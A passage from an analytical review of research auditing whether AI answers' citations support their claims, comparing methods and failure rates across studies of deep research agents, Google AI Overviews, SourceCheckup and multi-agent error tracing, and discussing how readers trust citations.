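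The fact check scores a citation 1 if the page supports the facts or is consistent with them, and 0 if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain. The half-supported answer about drug X should therefore score 0, the same as a claim about heart attacks alone. But the heart attack claim is both absent from the trial report and consistent with it, so the wording also allows a score of 1. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they give no rate of agreement.

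Several other choices probably lower the pass rate. For example, when a passage ends with a citation, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. This suits a model that cites once per paragraph, but it can penalize background sentences. A report might state that diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, then give drug X's effect on glucose and cite the trial. The first sentence, which the model may have written from memory, would fail because the program would check it against a trial cited only for the drug's effect.

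The judge also looks at one citation at a time, so a sentence that combines two sources can fail against each of them.

The relevance judge reads only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper gives no limit for the fact check. If the same limit applied, the fact check would treat any evidence beyond that point as absent. Goo and colleagues warned that this kind of error can multiply a failure rate.

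The sample may also be smaller than the reported 130 questions. Each model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which 130 questions can't produce. The table therefore probably covers about 30 questions per model, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

In a separate experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits. These are the shares that passed the fact check:

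| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. The figures fit that explanation, but the scoring could also contribute. If more searching produces longer passages with one citation at the end, the program will test more sentences against sources that weren't meant to support them. GPT-5.4's results also hardly change between 10 and 100 calls, and most of its fall comes in two sudden drops. Without the number of claims behind each percentage, it's hard to tell how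 much of the last drop is noise.

### Google's AI Overviews: 11% or 53%?

In 2026, two teams audited the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. One team's main failure rate was nearly five times the other's.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April and got 7,583 overviews. The model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the overviews into single facts, compared each fact with the full text of every page its overview cited, and gave each fact one of five labels.

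| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent. Omission was about 2.6 times as common as contradiction. In one case of omission, the answer said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned.

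The study's "vague" category is close to partial support, but the study counts it as consistent. In the study's example, an overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. The cited pages gave the date, the previous year's ending time and the ceremony's usual length. A strict reader would say the 10:30 claim goes beyond that evidence. Counting all vague claims as failures would raise the failure rate to 15.4%.

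Some of the 11.0% may be due to missing evidence. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, and over half of the inconsistent claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

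The check on Grok's verdicts was better at finding false alarms than misses. Annotators reviewed 20 claims with each of the five labels and agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts, including all 60 in the three inconsistent categories. Grok was too lenient on the other two claims, labeling one clear and the other vague. But the annotators checked only 20 of the 82,933 claims that Grok labeled clear. If 5% of those 82,933 claims lacked support, the failure rate would rise by about four points.

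For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned AI overviews for 96.4% of them. The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point, and could check 12,175 of them against the pages cited for them. HallOumi, a classifier from the company Oumi, classified 52.9% of those as unsupported. In an overview for the parent of a child with a bumped head, the advice to keep the child awake appeared on none of the cited pages.

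HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found 67 supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of these (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the other 33 (a specificity of 90.9%). If *p* is the true share of supported statements, a classifier with these error rates will accept

0.761*p* + (1 − 0.909)(1 − *p*)

of all statements. HallOumi accepted 47.1%, and solving for *p* gives

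*p* = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected estimate is that 43.3% of the statements had no support. The error rates used in the correction were estimated from only 100 statements, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 55%.

The main differences between the studies are these:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, mostly a few words long | Health questions averaging 44 words |
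| Unit | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence | Every page the overview cites | Only the pages cited for that unit |
| Facts with no citation of their own | Checked | Left out |
| Detector | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, with 8 billion parameters |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |

Correcting errors made by the detector, HallOumi, removes about 10 points of the 42-point gap. Grok's two known errors suggest it may be slightly lenient.

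The choice of evidence could account for much more. Suppose an overview cites the glucose trial after saying that Japan has approved drug X, and cites the Japanese regulator's notice in another bullet point. Xu and colleagues would accept the claim because the notice is among the overview's sources, while Agnoli and colleagues would reject it because the link beside the claim leads to the wrong page. Both judgments are valid because Xu and colleagues check whether the answer's sources contain the evidence, and Agnoli and colleagues check whether a reader who follows the citation will find it. Checking claims against more evidence also made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' study of medical answers.

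The effect of the unit being checked is harder to predict. Checking single facts, as Xu and colleagues do, should give a lower failure rate than checking whole sentences, because one unsupported fact is enough to fail a sentence. But Agnoli and colleagues pass a paragraph if at least half of its factual sentences pass. Under that rule, a bullet point with one sentence on glucose and another on heart attacks would count as supported even if only the glucose sentence passed. Checking each fact separately would show that the heart attack sentence is unsupported.

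Topic alone doesn't explain the gap. Health had the highest share of consistent claims in the study by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%, though the category had only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that the trending searches were much simpler than their questions, but simplicity made little difference within their own data. HallOumi classified 49.9% of statements as supported when the question was short and self-contained and 52.2% when it was among the least complex, compared with 47.1% overall. Even these simpler questions may be harder to answer from the web than a search for a film or a football team.

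Google may also have changed the product in the five months between the studies. Applying both methods to the same overviews would show how much each difference matters, but neither team did this.

### SourceCheckup and its physicians

Agnoli and colleagues note that their coders had no clinical training, whereas an earlier medical audit, SourceCheckup, used physicians. Its developers, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, describe the first version in *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

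The method generates medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It puts the questions to a model, splits each answer into statements, and has GPT-4 decide, for each statement, whether at least one of the answer's sources supports it. The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

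The best system, GPT-4 with web search, cited sources that failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For questions based on Reddit posts, only 30% of its answers were fully supported. Without web search, most models also invented many of their links. Gemini Pro's sources fully supported as few as 10% of its answers. These systems date from 2023 or early 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between support for individual statements and support for whole answers still matters. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found a similar gap, with 89% of claims consistent with the cited pages but only 42% of overviews free of inconsistent claims.

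To check GPT-4's judgments, physicians reviewed hundreds of statements with their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was usable as a judge, but the comparison slightly favours it. A consensus evens out individual mistakes, so a single doctor might also agree with it more often than with a colleague.

Clinical knowledge helps a judge catch some of these errors. GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which current flows one way. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which use less energy and send current both ways. A judge could easily mistake the page for support because it is about defibrillators and shocks. In another case, a model stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source concluded the opposite.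 SourceCheckup counts both claims as unsupported, although only the second contradicts its source.

### Tracing an unsupported sentence to its origin

An audit of finished answers shows which sentences lack support, but not how those sentences were produced. This matters for "deep research" systems, which divide the work among several language-model agents. A searcher passes summaries to a researcher, which passes notes to an orchestrator that assembles the report. An agent can add an unsupported detail or lose a citation at any handover.

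Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace such errors by comparing each agent's output with what that agent received:

1. Take a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but whose citations don't support it.
2. Collect every passage in the last agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages don't support all of it, the agent has "hallucinated" the rest.
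3. Remove the passages that had no citation. If the others no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
4. Look at the sentence's own citations. The agent may have attached none, or may have left out one that the sentence needs.
5. If the agent made none of these mistakes, go back to the agent that wrote the supporting passages and repeat the test. Stop on finding a mistake or reaching an original web page.

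Suppose a searcher correctly reports that drug X lowers glucose. The researcher adds that it reduces heart attacks, and the orchestrator copies both claims into the report with a citation to the trial. The orchestrator's sentence matches its input, so the error is traced back one step, to the researcher.

GPT-5 mini makes all these judgements. Its labels matched the human annotators' agreed labels for 76% of 50 sentences (kappa 0.62). Errors can accumulate over several steps, so the method is more reliable for finding patterns than for blaming an agent for a single sentence.

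The researchers applied it to three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a searcher writes summaries, but AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the pages found for a query together.

| System | Pages per summary | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent | One | 0.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | One | 14.9% |
| AI-Q | Several | 62.0% |

Combining pages is probably harder than summarising one, but the comparison isn't controlled. The systems use different models, and MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit have very different error rates on the same task. "Mistakes" also include missing citations, which are less likely when there is only one page to cite. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in only 3.8% of the extracts it copied from single pages.

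In the finished reports, 84.7% of AI-Q's errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, which choosing better links might fix. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model throughout, and the researchers suspect that model strength matters more here than how the agents are arranged.

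They then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
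| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources, and neither noticeably lowered quality. But the recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so gains of about five points on 50 questions could be partly due to chance. The rise in precision with extracts is clearer.

### What readers make of citations

The evidence suggests that readers often don't check sources and don't trust an answer less when its sources are poor, which makes overreach more harmful.

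*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy the answers were. Adding reference links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. The increase was the same for valid links as for broken or invented ones.

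In a smaller study, people did react to citation quality. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. People did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

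Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so even these participants may not have read the page. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the "valid" citations were the top Google results for the chatbot's answer, and nobody confirmed that they supported it. The experiment therefore compared on-topic pages with off-topic ones. Participants could spot an off-topic page from its address alone, but an address wouldn't show whether a page about drug X covers heart attacks.

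Experiments may not reflect ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. When users replied to an answer that contained something checkable, 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. That is more questioning than one might expect from the 9.8%, but asking a chatbot whether it is sure is different from reading its source, and the records don't show who clicked on a link. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or reports, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, so users often had nothing to click. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that looked for such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time and the saved records had lost some links.

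In the health study by Agnoli and colleagues, citations were not a sign of accuracy, so they were not a good reason to trust an overview more. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the points that physicians' marking schemes gave for accuracy and completeness, and those without earned 40.4%. An overview's score also had almost no relation to how well the cited pages supported its statements.

A different display might help readers judge support for themselves. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers expand a citation from the claim to an excerpt from the source, then to the evidence that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, people who used it revised AI-written claims much better than people who could chat with the papers, with about the same effort. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues that most checking tools aim to help people avoid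 factual errors, and proposes showing how a supported claim relates to its source. Such a display could mark the glucose result as the trial's finding and "adults with type 2 diabetes" as a generalisation from 80 people.

None of these experiments compared claims that a source fully supported with claims that it only partly supported. They show that citations can raise trust without good evidence behind them, but it is still unknown whether readers notice partial support. Partial support is probably harder to notice than a broken link or a page on another subject, because a reader who opens the source will find part of the claim there.

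### How the audits treat partial support

In their medical study, Zhang and colleagues used a separate label for partial support. Most of the other audits combine partial support with no support, so their failure rates don't show how often a source backs only part of a claim.

| Audit | Merges partial with no support? | What it can establish about partial support |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Doesn't test support | Nothing; it shows only whether a link works |
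| Onweller and colleagues | Yes | How often a page on the right topic fails to support the sentence, but not whether it supports part of it |
| Xu and colleagues | In part: "vague" has its own label but counts as consistent | How many single facts lack support, but not how many sentences mix supported and unsupported facts |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Yes, for sentences; a paragraph passes if half its sentences do | Roughly how often the citation beside a statement fails to support it |
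| Stanford HAI on SourceCheckup | Yes: each statement is either supported or not | How many answers mix supported and unsupported statements or have no support at all |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Yes: "hallucination" covers both | Which step introduced a sentence without full support, but not how much of the sentence had support |
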